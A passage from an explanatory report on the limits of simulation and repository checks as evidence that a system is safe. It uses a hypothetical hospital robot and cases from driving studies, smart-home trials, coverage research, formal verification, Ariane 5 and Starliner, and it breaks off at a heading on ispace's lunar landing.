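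The simulation was useful for predicting danger on the track. The car came too close in five of eight track runs of cases it had failed in simulation, and in one of those runs it hit the dummy. It came too close in one of 15 runs of cases it had passed. On that run, the distance fell to 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The researchers had already classed the case as only marginally safe because very similar cases had failed. One failure in 15 is a false clearance rate of about 7%, but with so few runs the true rate could be several times higher or lower.

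The digital track included every bump and crack in the road surface, yet the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. The researchers suspect the simulator handled a slight uphill slope imprecisely. They also list sparser laser-scanner data, artificial camera images and errors in the car's GPS starting position as possible causes of the differences, but they could not say how much each contributed.

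### Timing and delay

A simulated car can turn its wheels as soon as its software issues a command, but a real car's motor needs time to receive the command and move. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) give this delay as one likely reason a small real car drove less smoothly than its digital twin.

The car was a 1:16 scale model on an 11-metre track, and three neural networks steered it in turn. To make the simulation and the real setup alike, the team matched the position, field of view and frame rate of the cameras, built the virtual track from a photograph of the real one, and calibrated the steering motor so that each command produced the same angle in both.

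In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps in each environment without leaving the track, but the real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. The study does not give the length of the delay. At the car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second would let it travel 14 centimetres before it responded, more than a quarter of the track's width.

Stocco and colleagues then made driving harder by adding blur, noise, fog and other disturbances to the camera images. Of the 86 test configurations they list as completed in simulation, the car failed 25 (29%) on the real track. In four of these it left the track briefly and recovered, and in the other 21 it could not get back. Besides the delay, possible reasons include floor friction, battery voltage and sudden changes in light, which also affect the real car. They had also trained a separate copy of each network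 for each environment, so some of the difference may come from the training rather than the simulator.

Some of the disturbances were patterns that the researchers had designed to mislead a neural network. With these, the simulated car did worse than the real one in 16 of 36 configurations and better in none. The simulator therefore understated the effect of ordinary image problems and overstated the effect of deliberate attacks, so the team could not have corrected its results by applying one safety margin to all of them.

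The real-world test in a paired trial also has timing errors. On the Californian track, a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown because the equipment could not start it automatically. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which can change how quickly it reacts.

Delays that matter to the hospital robot may appear only when several things happen at once. Suppose it travels at one metre per second and takes an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a person while it is calling a lift by radio. It then moves 30 centimetres further before it brakes. A simulator that runs the same software on a fast office computer could miss this delay.

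### An oracle that checks the wrong moment or quantity

Delay can also affect whether a system passes a test. Zhan and colleagues told lamps to switch on or off in SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and in a real home. In each trial, they checked the result after a set interval, which could be as short as 0.05 seconds. The lamps passed all 240 trials in simulation. In the real home, the team checked every trial in four ways.

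| What the check asked | Failures in 240 real trials |
|---|---|
| Had the change taken effect when the command came back as complete? | 240 |
| Did the home's software report the right state at the chosen moment? | 20 |
| Did a camera show the lamp in the right state at the chosen moment? | 42 |
| Was the lamp in the right state once everything had settled? | 0 |

The false clearance rate for the same 240 trials ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on which check is used as the oracle. In at least 22 trials, the software reported the correct lamp state while the camera showed the lamp in the wrong state. At intervals of up to a quarter of a second, the camera recorded failures only after commands to switch off, when the lamp was still lit.

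To make sure the camera was a reliable test oracle, the researchers first checked in each session that it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one by a set margin. They rejected sessions in which dusk or sunlight spoiled the contrast. If a measurement was missing or unreliable, they recorded no verdict rather than a pass.

The false clearances followed a pattern. The team calculated how often each type of check had failed in earlier trials, then used those rates to forecast failures in a new arrangement where a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all eleven sessions, this forecast was more accurate than one that left out the type of check. But in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a simple table of each device's past delays was more accurate than the team's forecast. These sessions compared reality with the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not with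 SimuHome, so they do not show that the simulator's own errors can be forecast equally well.

Every lamp eventually reached the right state, and a lamp that goes dark a quarter of a second late harms nobody. The researchers deliberately chose harmless devices because nobody can safely rehearse false clearances with real burners. They also chose very short intervals, so a household would not notice failures at the rate of 42 in 240. At two other sites with different equipment, they found no false clearances in 200 trials, but the software there waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it, and the cameras could not time events shorter than a second. The experiment is good evidence that the verdict can depend on the moment chosen, but it cannot show how often this happens with dangerous machines.

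The hospital robot could easily have the same problem. If the maker's oracle reads the robot's own record of its speed, the robot passes an emergency stop test as soon as that record shows zero, even if the wheels are still sliding on a wet floor.

An oracle can also measure the wrong quantity. Stocco and colleagues found that the real and simulated cars took different paths across the track, although their steering commands showed no statistically significant difference. Comparing only the commands would have suggested that the simulator was accurate.

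An oracle discards information when it reduces even a well-chosen quantity to pass or fail. One case tested on the Californian track had passed in simulation with a distance of 5.45 metres, and Fremont and colleagues had classed it as robustly safe. One of its track runs also passed, with a distance of 2.79 metres, although the safety margin had shrunk from almost three metres to 29 centimetres.

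### Scenarios nobody wrote

Paired trials reveal errors only in the scenarios that testers choose to run. In the Californian trials, the pedestrian always walked in a straight line at one metre per second. The trials varied only when she set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. They did not include a pedestrian who ran, turned back or crossed with a friend.

Automatic search is valuable, but it can only vary the things its designers have listed. The failures it found in this study formed irregular clusters, which a few hand-picked tests would probably have missed. Some of these failures were never tested on the track because the equipment for moving the dummy could not easily reproduce them.

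Research on lane keeping often uses even simpler conditions. Birchler and colleagues describe the usual set-up as a sunny day on a single flat road surrounded by plain green grass. This set-up helps researchers isolate one skill and compare methods, but it doesn't show how a system handles rain, junctions or other traffic.

Real equipment also behaves in ways that few developers would think to simulate. In the smart home, someone opened and closed a door sensor 20 times and the system recorded 85 changes, about twice as many as it should have. When someone switched on a television directly, the home's software kept reporting the old state, for around 160 seconds or more in two measured cases. A hospital lift that reported its doors open twice, or reported them closed two minutes late, could cause similar errors in the robot's behaviour. The simulator would include these faults only if somebody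 had already seen them in a lift.

### Simulators that vary between runs

A test is flaky if its result changes when nobody has changed anything. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco call a test "hard flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In a milder form of flakiness, the measurements vary between runs, but the verdict may still be the same each time.

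According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), the variation arises because computers round numbers during physics calculations, run parallel tasks in a different order each time, pass messages with varying delays and take varying amounts of time to process an image. These small differences accumulate during a run until the simulated robot takes another path. The system under test can also cause variation. In one system that Valle and colleagues studied, which assigns lifts to passengers, the simulator is perfectly repeatable but the assignment program makes random choices.

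Valle and colleagues cite a study of automated driving by Amini and colleagues in which the milder form of flakiness affected 4% to 68% of tests, depending on the set-up, and hard flakiness reached 74% in some configurations.

A flaky simulator makes a perfect record easier to obtain. Suppose the hospital robot fails a scenario in one simulated run out of ten. If the company repeats every failed run once and keeps the second result, it will record a pass for that scenario 99% of the time. Anyone who reads "10,000 out of 10,000" should ask how the company treated repeated runs. Some developers discard flaky tests, which can hide the same failures.

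Fremont and colleagues measured this variation on their own system by simulating four of the track runs five times each with identical settings. They compared runs using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest mismatch between two recorded paths in metres or seconds. Repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4 on average, and from the track run by about 5 to 11. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

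Results also vary between real runs of the same test. In five runs of one track case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Another case had a near miss at 1.94 metres in one of its three runs, so a team that ran it only once would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Comparing one simulated run with one real run can therefore make a simulator look better or worse than it is.

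### Mistakes shared by the simulator and the system

Because one simulator may be wrong, adding another can help if the two have different weaknesses. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe a 70-metre road with three bends on which the same driving network stays in its lane in one simulator but leaves it in two others.

MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car fails in both. A selection of these failures was repeated five times in a simulator that the search had not used, and a failure counted as valid only if it happened every time. On average, 70% of the failures found by MultiSim were valid, compared with 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, and 47% for a search in one simulator. The last comparison is a little unfair to the single-simulator search, because its failures had to recur in both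 of the other simulators.

In this study, a failure counts as "valid" if another simulator reproduced it, and nobody drove these roads in a real car. The method is better suited to removing false alarms than to finding false clearances, because it gives low priority to roads on which the car fails in only one simulator. A developer looking for bugs may reasonably ignore those roads, but someone deciding whether a car is ready should examine them, since that one simulator may be the realistic one.

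Zhan and colleagues repeated 160 of the lamp trials in a second public smart-home simulator, S5-HES, which revealed no errors that SimuHome had missed. S5-HES's clock moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate the 40 checks made after 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, its results were identical to SimuHome's, and both simulators passed 21 trials in which the camera showed the lamp in the wrong state.

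Accepting only trials that passed in both simulators would have lowered the false clearance rate from 18.75% to 17.5%. This small reduction came entirely from dropping the shortest interval, where failures were most common. Neither simulator reproduced the delay between a command and a visible change in the lamp. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together in much the same way.

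The system and its simulator can also share a mistake. On the Californian project, the simulation and the real car used the same detailed maps. The researchers report no error in them, but a kerb misplaced on the map could have been misplaced in the same way in the simulation. The car would then have followed its map perfectly in simulation but driven over the real kerb on the track.

The hospital robot can have the same problem if its maker uses one floor plan for both navigation and the simulated hospital. Suppose the hospital fitted handrails after the plan was drawn, narrowing a corridor by 20 centimetres. The robot may pass 10,000 simulated deliveries down that corridor, and it would also pass in a second simulator built from the same plan, but a single real delivery might reveal the handrails.

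### What the robot's maker can claim

The maker needs to combine its simulated runs with an allowance for false clearances. The calculation below uses only elementary probability and does not come from any of the studies above.

A delivery that fails in the field either fails in simulation too or passes there. The probability of a field failure is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(field failure) = P(fails in both) + P(passes in simulation) × false clearance risk

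The first part cannot be greater than the probability of failing in simulation. The second cannot be greater than the false clearance risk, because the probability it is multiplied by is at most 1. This gives

field failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + false clearance risk

The maker has 10,000 simulated runs without a failure, which limit the simulated failure probability to about 0.03% by the 3/n bound. Suppose it also runs 100 paired trials, and the robot passes all of them in both simulation and reality. The exact form of the same bound limits the false clearance risk to 2.95%. The two limits add up to 2.98%.

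Each of the two limits has 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so the combined claim has at least 90% confidence. To have 95% confidence in the whole claim, the maker must calculate each part at 97.5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7%.

| Clean simulated runs | Clean paired trials | Limit on field failures, with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
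| 10,000 | 100 | 2.98% |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.95% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

Running ten times as many paired trials reduces the limit to about a ninth, while running a hundred times as many simulations barely changes it. At 200 deliveries a day, a 3% failure rate would mean six failures a day, whereas the simulated runs alone had suggested at most one every 17 days.

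The 100 real deliveries alone would support almost the same claim, that the failure probability is at most 2.95% with 95% confidence. The simulated runs are still useful because they let the maker find and fix many failures before the robot meets a patient. After a software update, the maker could also repeat the simulations overnight and keep the 3% claim without another 100 deliveries on the ward, if it can justify assuming that the false clearance risk has not changed. That assumption needs its own evidence, since an update can make the robot depend on something that the simulator models badly.

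The usual conditions for the 3/n bound, such as a realistic operational profile, also apply to the paired trials. The 3% figure holds only if the 100 trials produce no real failures. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7%, and the published comparisons suggest that failures are likely.

| Study | What counted as a failure in reality | Simulated passes compared with reality | Real failures |
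|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Car too close to the pedestrian | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Lamp visibly in the wrong state at the chosen moment | 240 | 42 (17.5%) |
| Stocco and colleagues | Model car off the track | 86 | 25 (29%) |

All three teams chose difficult conditions, so these rates are probably higher than a robot would have on routine deliveries. They are still hundreds of times higher than the 0.03% the maker could claim if its simulator were perfect.

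Collecting enough paired trials to close that gap is slow. On the Californian track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 1,000 paired trials would take 20 working days, plus the set-up. The hospital robot could make 1,000 routine deliveries in five days, but its maker could not use real patients to repeat the near-collisions it had simulated.

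## What do passing repository checks show, and what do they leave out?

The robot's maker needs weeks to collect 1,000 paired trials, but it can rerun every check in its repository overnight, and all of them pass. None of these checks involves a real ward, so they cannot replace the missing trials. They do establish other things, depending on the kind of check.

### Unit and regression tests

Suppose a developer has written two unit tests for the function that decides when the robot brakes for a person ahead. The function takes the distance to the person in metres and the closing speed, which is how fast the gap is shrinking in metres per second. The robot brakes if the gap would close in less than two seconds.

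```python
def should_brake(distance, closing_speed):
    seconds_left = distance / closing_speed
    if seconds_left < 2:
        return True
    return False

def test_brakes_when_close():
    assert should_brake(1.0, 1.0) == True

def test_drives_on_when_far():
    assert should_brake(10.0, 1.0) == False
```

Both tests pass, which shows that the function gives the expected answer for these two pairs of numbers. If the company reruns them after every change, they also serve as regression tests, which check whether something that used to work still does.

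The developer chose both the test inputs and the expected answers. If she believes two seconds is enough warning when a loaded robot needs three, the function and its tests contain the same mistake, and the tests will keep passing.

### Code coverage

The two tests execute every line of the function and take both branches, so a coverage tool reports 100%, but the function still fails in two cases. When the robot follows a porter who walks at exactly its own speed, the closing speed is zero, and the program divides by zero and crashes. When the porter walks faster than the robot, the closing speed is negative, so the answer is also negative and therefore less than two, and the robot brakes for someone who is walking away from it.

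Coverage does not measure which inputs the code ran with or whether anyone checked the result, so the two tests would still score 100% if the developer deleted their expected answers. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test cannot find a bug in code it never runs. Researchers have disagreed about how reassuring high coverage is.

In the best-known study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made 31,000 test suites of 3 to 3,000 tests by selecting randomly from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They used mutation testing to measure how well each suite found faults. In this method, a tool makes small changes to the program, such as reversing a condition, and counts how many of the altered versions cause a test to fail.

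Suites with higher coverage caught more of these artificial faults, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness dropped to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which reads Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one very similar to what aviation rules require for the most critical software, predicted effectiveness no better than a count of executed statements. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage to find under-tested code but not as a target.

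The study was limited by its use of artificial faults. Few of its random suites reached very high coverage, so it provides little evidence about programs at or near 100% coverage. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a strong correlation across 250 Java projects and found that test suite size added nothing to the prediction.

Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers raise coverage by writing more tests, and earlier work had found that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage could not be achieved in practice. Across 231 real faults, suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault,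 and were also larger.

Other evidence since 2014 is mostly favourable to test coverage as a measure. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues examined the history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. Google built coverage figures into its developers' everyday tools and reported measurable improvements in test quality and code review.

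Language models now write many tests, usually by reading the code being tested. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model saw the corrected version of a method in one round and the buggy version in another. With the corrected code, coverage helped indicate which models' tests would catch bugs that later changes might introduce. With the buggy code, coverage did not reliably indicate whether the tests exposed the existing bug. If the robot's maker asks a model to write tests for `should_brake`, one of them might confirm that the robot brakes for the departing porter, and coverage would still be 100%.

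On balance, higher coverage usually goes with better tests, and the 2014 result looks too pessimistic as a general rule. But all these studies compare test suites by how many faults they find in the code. The maker cannot use them to turn 100% coverage into a probability that the robot will fail.

### Tests that give the wrong verdict on a patch

AI-written patches have recently provided a way to measure how often tests accept incorrect code or reject correct code. In each of the 500 tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI system receives a bug report from an open-source project and the project's code. The system writes a patch, which is then run through automated tests to check whether it fixes the bug.

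In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that AI models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the bug report. The share among all 500 tasks is probably lower, since OpenAI chose difficult ones, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI judged that about 30% of the 731 tasks it examined in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

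In 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench tasks. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human work. Maintainers reject patches for untidy code as well as for bugs, and the AI systems had no chance to respond to criticism, so the result does not mean that half the patches were faulty.

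These figures describe the quality of tests and cannot show how often a hospital robot would hurt someone. Benchmarks also use tests unusually, because a test written for one person's fix has to judge many different fixes. The robot's own tests may well be better. Still, the audits show that a pass or fail result may itself need checking, even in a benchmark labeled "Verified".

### What a failed check is worth

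Repository checks are still among the most useful tools a developer has, mainly because of what happens when they fail. Suppose that one in ten changes to the robot's code introduces a fault, and that the tests catch 60% of the faulty changes and wrongly fail 1% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others.

If the tests fail, the probability that the change is faulty rises from 10% to 87%, and if they pass, it falls to about 4%. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. The tests also reveal a fault within minutes, while the developer still remembers what she changed. Finding the same fault on a ward might take a day of paired trials or injure a patient.

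A test failure is useful only if the tests rarely fail good code. If they wrongly failed 30% of good changes, a failure would raise the probability of a fault to only 18%, and developers would soon start ignoring failures.

### Checks that never ran

A green tick can also appear when some of the checks did not run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a set of checks that software must pass before release, for a program that detects problems in sensor data. The gate included two checks for false alarms and eight for consistency. On one recorded run, it skipped both false-alarm checks and two of the consistency checks but still reported a pass. The problem lasted about two weeks.

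One of the databases was not ready when the checks began, so every check that needed it stopped with an error. The gate excluded those checks and found no violations among the rest. There were no false-alarm results at all, so the violation count was zero, which the gate treated as a pass. The only outward sign was that the run took just 48 seconds, because much of the work never happened. Python's `all()` function can cause the same mistake because it returns `True` for an empty list.

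Jeon changed the gate to compare the number of completed checks with the number it should have run, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run failed immediately. The system is private, so outsiders cannot inspect it, but the mistake is easy to understand and the fix takes little work. The hospital should ask how many of the robot's checks ran, how many the software skipped, and whether a skipped check counts as a pass.

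### Static analysis

A good static analysis tool might well have flagged the division in `should_brake`. Such a tool doesn't rely on chosen inputs, so it can find errors on paths that the tests never take.

A clean report means different things for different tools. No tool can settle every question about every program, so designers have to accept some false alarms, some missed errors, or both. A "sound" analyser misses no error of the kind it covers, provided its assumptions about the programming language and the computer are correct. A report from such a tool that division by zero is impossible is therefore strong evidence that it won't occur. Most everyday tools are not sound, and a clean report from one means only that it found nothing. Developers can also switch warnings off, so readers need to know which ones were on.

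If a robot needs three seconds to stop but its code starts braking two seconds before a collision, neither kind of tool would flag the error, because the code correctly implements the wrong requirement.

### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input at once. Suppose the developer changes `should_brake` so that the robot drives on when the closing speed is zero or negative. An engineer could then prove that, for every positive distance and closing speed, the function returns `True` whenever a collision would occur in less than two seconds. No practical number of tests could establish this. The proof would still assume that the distance is in metres, that the sensor measured it correctly, and that the brakes respond to the result.

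Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, investigated how much such assumptions matter. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which stores copies of data on several computers and has a computer-checked proof. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading and testing the code.

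| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when only part of it came |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once |
| The tools that check the proof | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could lead the tool to accept an incorrect program |

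Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many protocol bugs. The proofs had therefore worked very well where they applied. All 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of code and specification that the proofs relied on but did not verify. The researchers built a toolkit to test those lines, and it can automatically detect 13 of the bugs.

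Three prototypes are a small sample, and proofs have since become more common in working software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023) surveys verified systems in use and discusses which kinds of system may not suit formal verification.

It also matters whether a proof covers the code or only the design. Verdi's proof covers its code, which implements the Raft protocol, but many programmers write Raft by hand from a design that someone else has verified. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that such code is only as solid as the programmers' assumptions, and that formal specifications are rarely complete. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 2017 study offers stronger evidence for the same point, because it found bugs even in systems with proofs of their code.

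### Reviews, builds and documents

A review record can show that someone other than the author approved a change, but not that the reviewer understood it. Reviewers tend to concentrate on the lines that changed, so a colleague might approve a new sensor driver that reports distance in centimetres without opening `should_brake`. A person 80 centimetres away would then appear to be 80 seconds away, and the robot would not brake.

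After an accident or a recall, engineers need build records to identify exactly which version of the program was on the robot. But even an accurate build record doesn't show whether that program is safe.

The record must also include whatever the build downloads from elsewhere. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) cites a nightly build of PyTorch, a machine learning library, that fetched a malicious package called torchtriton from a public index instead of the project's own index. Reused parts can also cause bugs when they aren't malicious. In the 2019 survey reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, a quarter of the 32 respondents who answered a question about bugs reported some that came from reuse, with causes such as version conflicts and incompatible parts. Only 19% of 33 respondents had specifically verified and validated the software or other material they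 reused, and 56% had not.

Documents such as hazard analyses and manuals show what their writers considered and intended, but not what the hospital's staff do. Software can check each document's format and completeness, but documents that pass these checks may still contradict each other.

Liu describes this happening in his own system for producing research reports. In July 2026, a batch passed every automatic check. Its record of points added up to 60, and the accompanying certificate correctly showed a fail, but the final report listed 100 points and a "Gold" result. Each file followed the rules for its own format, and the tests of individual functions never opened the finished files together. The program that generated the files and the program that checked them also shared some code and assumptions, so an error could affect both.

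Liu proposes that a separate program should recalculate the result from the original record and block the release if any file disagrees. He has not yet compared this method with existing ones. His three examples all come from his own research programme, so they show that such contradictions happen but not how often. The robot's maker could easily write a manual that allows a load of 40 kilograms while its braking analysis assumes 25, and both documents could still have the right headings, signatures and version numbers.

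### From the repository to the installed machine

Even if everything in the repository is correct and consistent, the robot on the ward also depends on its settings for that hospital, the calibration of its sensors, the drivers that connect its software to its hardware, the hardware itself, and data such as the floor plan. A repository can store copies or descriptions of some of these, but it doesn't contain their present state. A change to configuration data can also crash software whose code has not changed, as in the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

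Jeon found two such differences in the system with the faulty gate. The repository described a database table with three columns, but the table in use had eight, and nothing in the repository could have revealed this. Another table held 124,432 sensor readings, many labeled as coming from a pressure gauge or a temperature probe, but software had generated every reading.

Chen, Huai and colleagues describe this gap unusually clearly in *ETA*, a robotics paper published in August 2026. Their software lets a language model control a robot arm one action at a time. With the strongest model they tried, a version of the software completed 117 of 130 simulated tasks within five attempts. They also wrote code to connect their system to a real arm and checked that code carefully.

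The checks confirmed, among other things, that the source code includes drivers for the cameras and the arm, prevents two programs from controlling the arm at once, and rejects movements beyond set limits. The ETA team states that passing these checks is not evidence that the computer can reach the devices, that their calibration is current, that the arm will avoid collisions, or that it can complete a task. They call the level they have reached "interface integration". The two higher levels cover single actions on the real hardware and complete tasks, and success in simulation does not count towards either.

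The ETA paper also lists the evidence the team would need from each series of trials on a real robot. The table pairs some of this evidence with the closest items in the team's repository.

| In the repository | Evidence from the real robot |
|---|---|
| Code that rejects movements beyond set limits | Tests in which the robot blocks such movements |
| Source code for the drivers | Health checks on the devices, with their hardware and firmware versions |
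| Source files for calibration | The date of the last calibration and the errors it measured |
| A list of the software packages required | A record of what the machine actually had installed |
| Procedures for stopping | A test of the emergency stop before the trials, with a named position for the supervisor |

The team has not yet run a formal series of tests, but development tests on the arm have revealed two problems. The real cameras produced much less complete depth measurements than the simulated cameras, so the system often had poor estimates of where to grasp an object. Some sideways grasps also ended in a protective stop because the arm exceeded its acceleration limit. The researchers suspect that the controller's settings or the shape of the planned path caused this, but they don't have the measurements to be sure.

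## What went wrong when systems that had passed their tests entered service?

The ETA team found its two problems while the robot arm was still in development, so they did little harm. The four systems below had been tested extensively, but nobody noticed the gap in the evidence until a rocket was climbing, a capsule was in space, a lander was above the Moon, or an update had reached millions of computers. Official investigators or the operators later explained what the tests had left out.

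### Ariane 5 flight 501

Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it swerved, broke up and exploded. An independent board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions investigated the accident. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to a number that was too large for the format in which the software tried to store it.

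The number came from the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements and sends the data to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. They were practically the same as the units on the older Ariane 4, which had worked well.

Part of the unit's software aligns it before lift-off and has no use in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let this part keep running for a while so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last seconds. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

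The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit while the software was running, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The conversion failed in the backup unit 36.7 seconds into the sequence, about ten seconds before the alignment software would have stopped by itself. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

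Before the flight, the supplier had rigorously tested the two inertial units under conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to produce. Engineers had also run many closed-loop simulations, in which the flight computer's commands moved a simulated rocket and the rocket's motion determined the computer's next inputs. These covered the planned trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced the inertial units. The supplier's tests used the real units but not the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. As a result, no test combined the real units with that trajectory.

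The project had planned to include the real units in the simulations and feed them artificial signals. It dropped the plan in 1992 because the units already counted as fully qualified, the test electronics could not produce signals as precise as the navigation software needed, and only a model could imitate a unit breaking down. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but said it would have been better to give up some accuracy and test the whole system together. The models had high fidelity for studying how precisely Ariane 5 would navigate, but they could not show whether the unit would keep running because they did not contain its software.

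The engineers had looked for this kind of error in the code and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed in flight, because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or far from the limit. Lions and his colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The source code did not refer to any justification either, so an outside reviewer would have struggled to spot the assumption. A static analysis tool could have flagged the same seven variables, and the project could have dismissed the warnings for the same reasons.

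The board made 14 recommendations. These included switching off the alignment software after lift-off, putting trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and running complete closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as technically feasible. The board also wanted external reviewers to examine the substance of arguments instead of just confirming that checks had been made. After the flight, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the recorded trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the units' failure exactly. A simulation could therefore have revealed the fault before the launch.

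### Starliner's first orbital flight

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. The capsule launched on its first orbital flight, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. Boeing had tested the capsule's software separately for each part of the mission. John Mulholland, the company's programme manager, explained in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more logical to divide the mission up.

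Boeing had also run joint simulations with United Launch Alliance, which makes the Atlas V rocket that carried the capsule. The simulations ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, and the first error took effect after that. Starliner sets its mission clock by reading the time from the rocket's computer. It should have done so during the final countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time, but a coding error made it read the time too early, nearly 11 hours before launch.

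About half an hour after lift-off, the capsule was due to fire its engines to enter a stable orbit. Its clock showed that the time for this manoeuvre had passed many hours earlier, so the software skipped it. Controllers in Houston had trouble reaching the capsule by radio, and by the time they had commanded the manoeuvre, the capsule had used too much propellant to reach the station. Mulholland said that running the joint simulation for "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error.

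After the missed manoeuvre, Boeing's engineers searched the rest of the software during the flight and found a second error. Before re-entry, Starliner discards its service module, which carries thrusters and propellant. The module's propulsion controller needs a "jet map", a table describing the thrusters and valves, whose arrangement changes once the module separates. Boeing had loaded only the map for the complete spacecraft, so the discarded module could have struck the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield. NASA's safety advisers warned of a potential "catastrophic spacecraft failure", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel*.

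Boeing had run a qualification test of this part of the software, but with an emulator in place of the real controller. The real one was in New Mexico, where another team was using it to test-fire the thrusters. The emulator did not have the correct jet map either, so the test did not reveal the mistake. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the sequence with it instead of the emulator, found the error within two days and sent the capsule a correction before it left orbit.

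The capsule landed safely on 22 December. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), which also contained the first findings on Starliner, reported that intervention from the ground had prevented the loss of the vehicle in both cases and that Boeing's processes had offered many chances to catch the errors. The controllers who saved the capsule were a part of readiness that no simulator covers, and they succeeded even though the radio link failed to connect properly 37 times in two days.

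The joint investigation made 80 recommendations. According to Burghardt (2020), in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, 21 of them concern testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test of the mission before every flight. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* reports that these tests should use as much flight hardware as possible. The Ariane board had asked for almost the same thing 24 years earlier.

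Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said that insufficient oversight by NASA had let the software problems go unnoticed. Burghardt reports that NASA may have given more attention to SpaceX because it developed software in a less traditional way, while Boeing's methods were familiar. If so, NASA checked Boeing's software less closely because it trusted the process that produced it. Mulholland denied that his team had taken shortcuts, and the published findings give no grounds to doubt him. Each decision to split or shorten a test had a plausible practical reason.

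### ispace's first lunar landing

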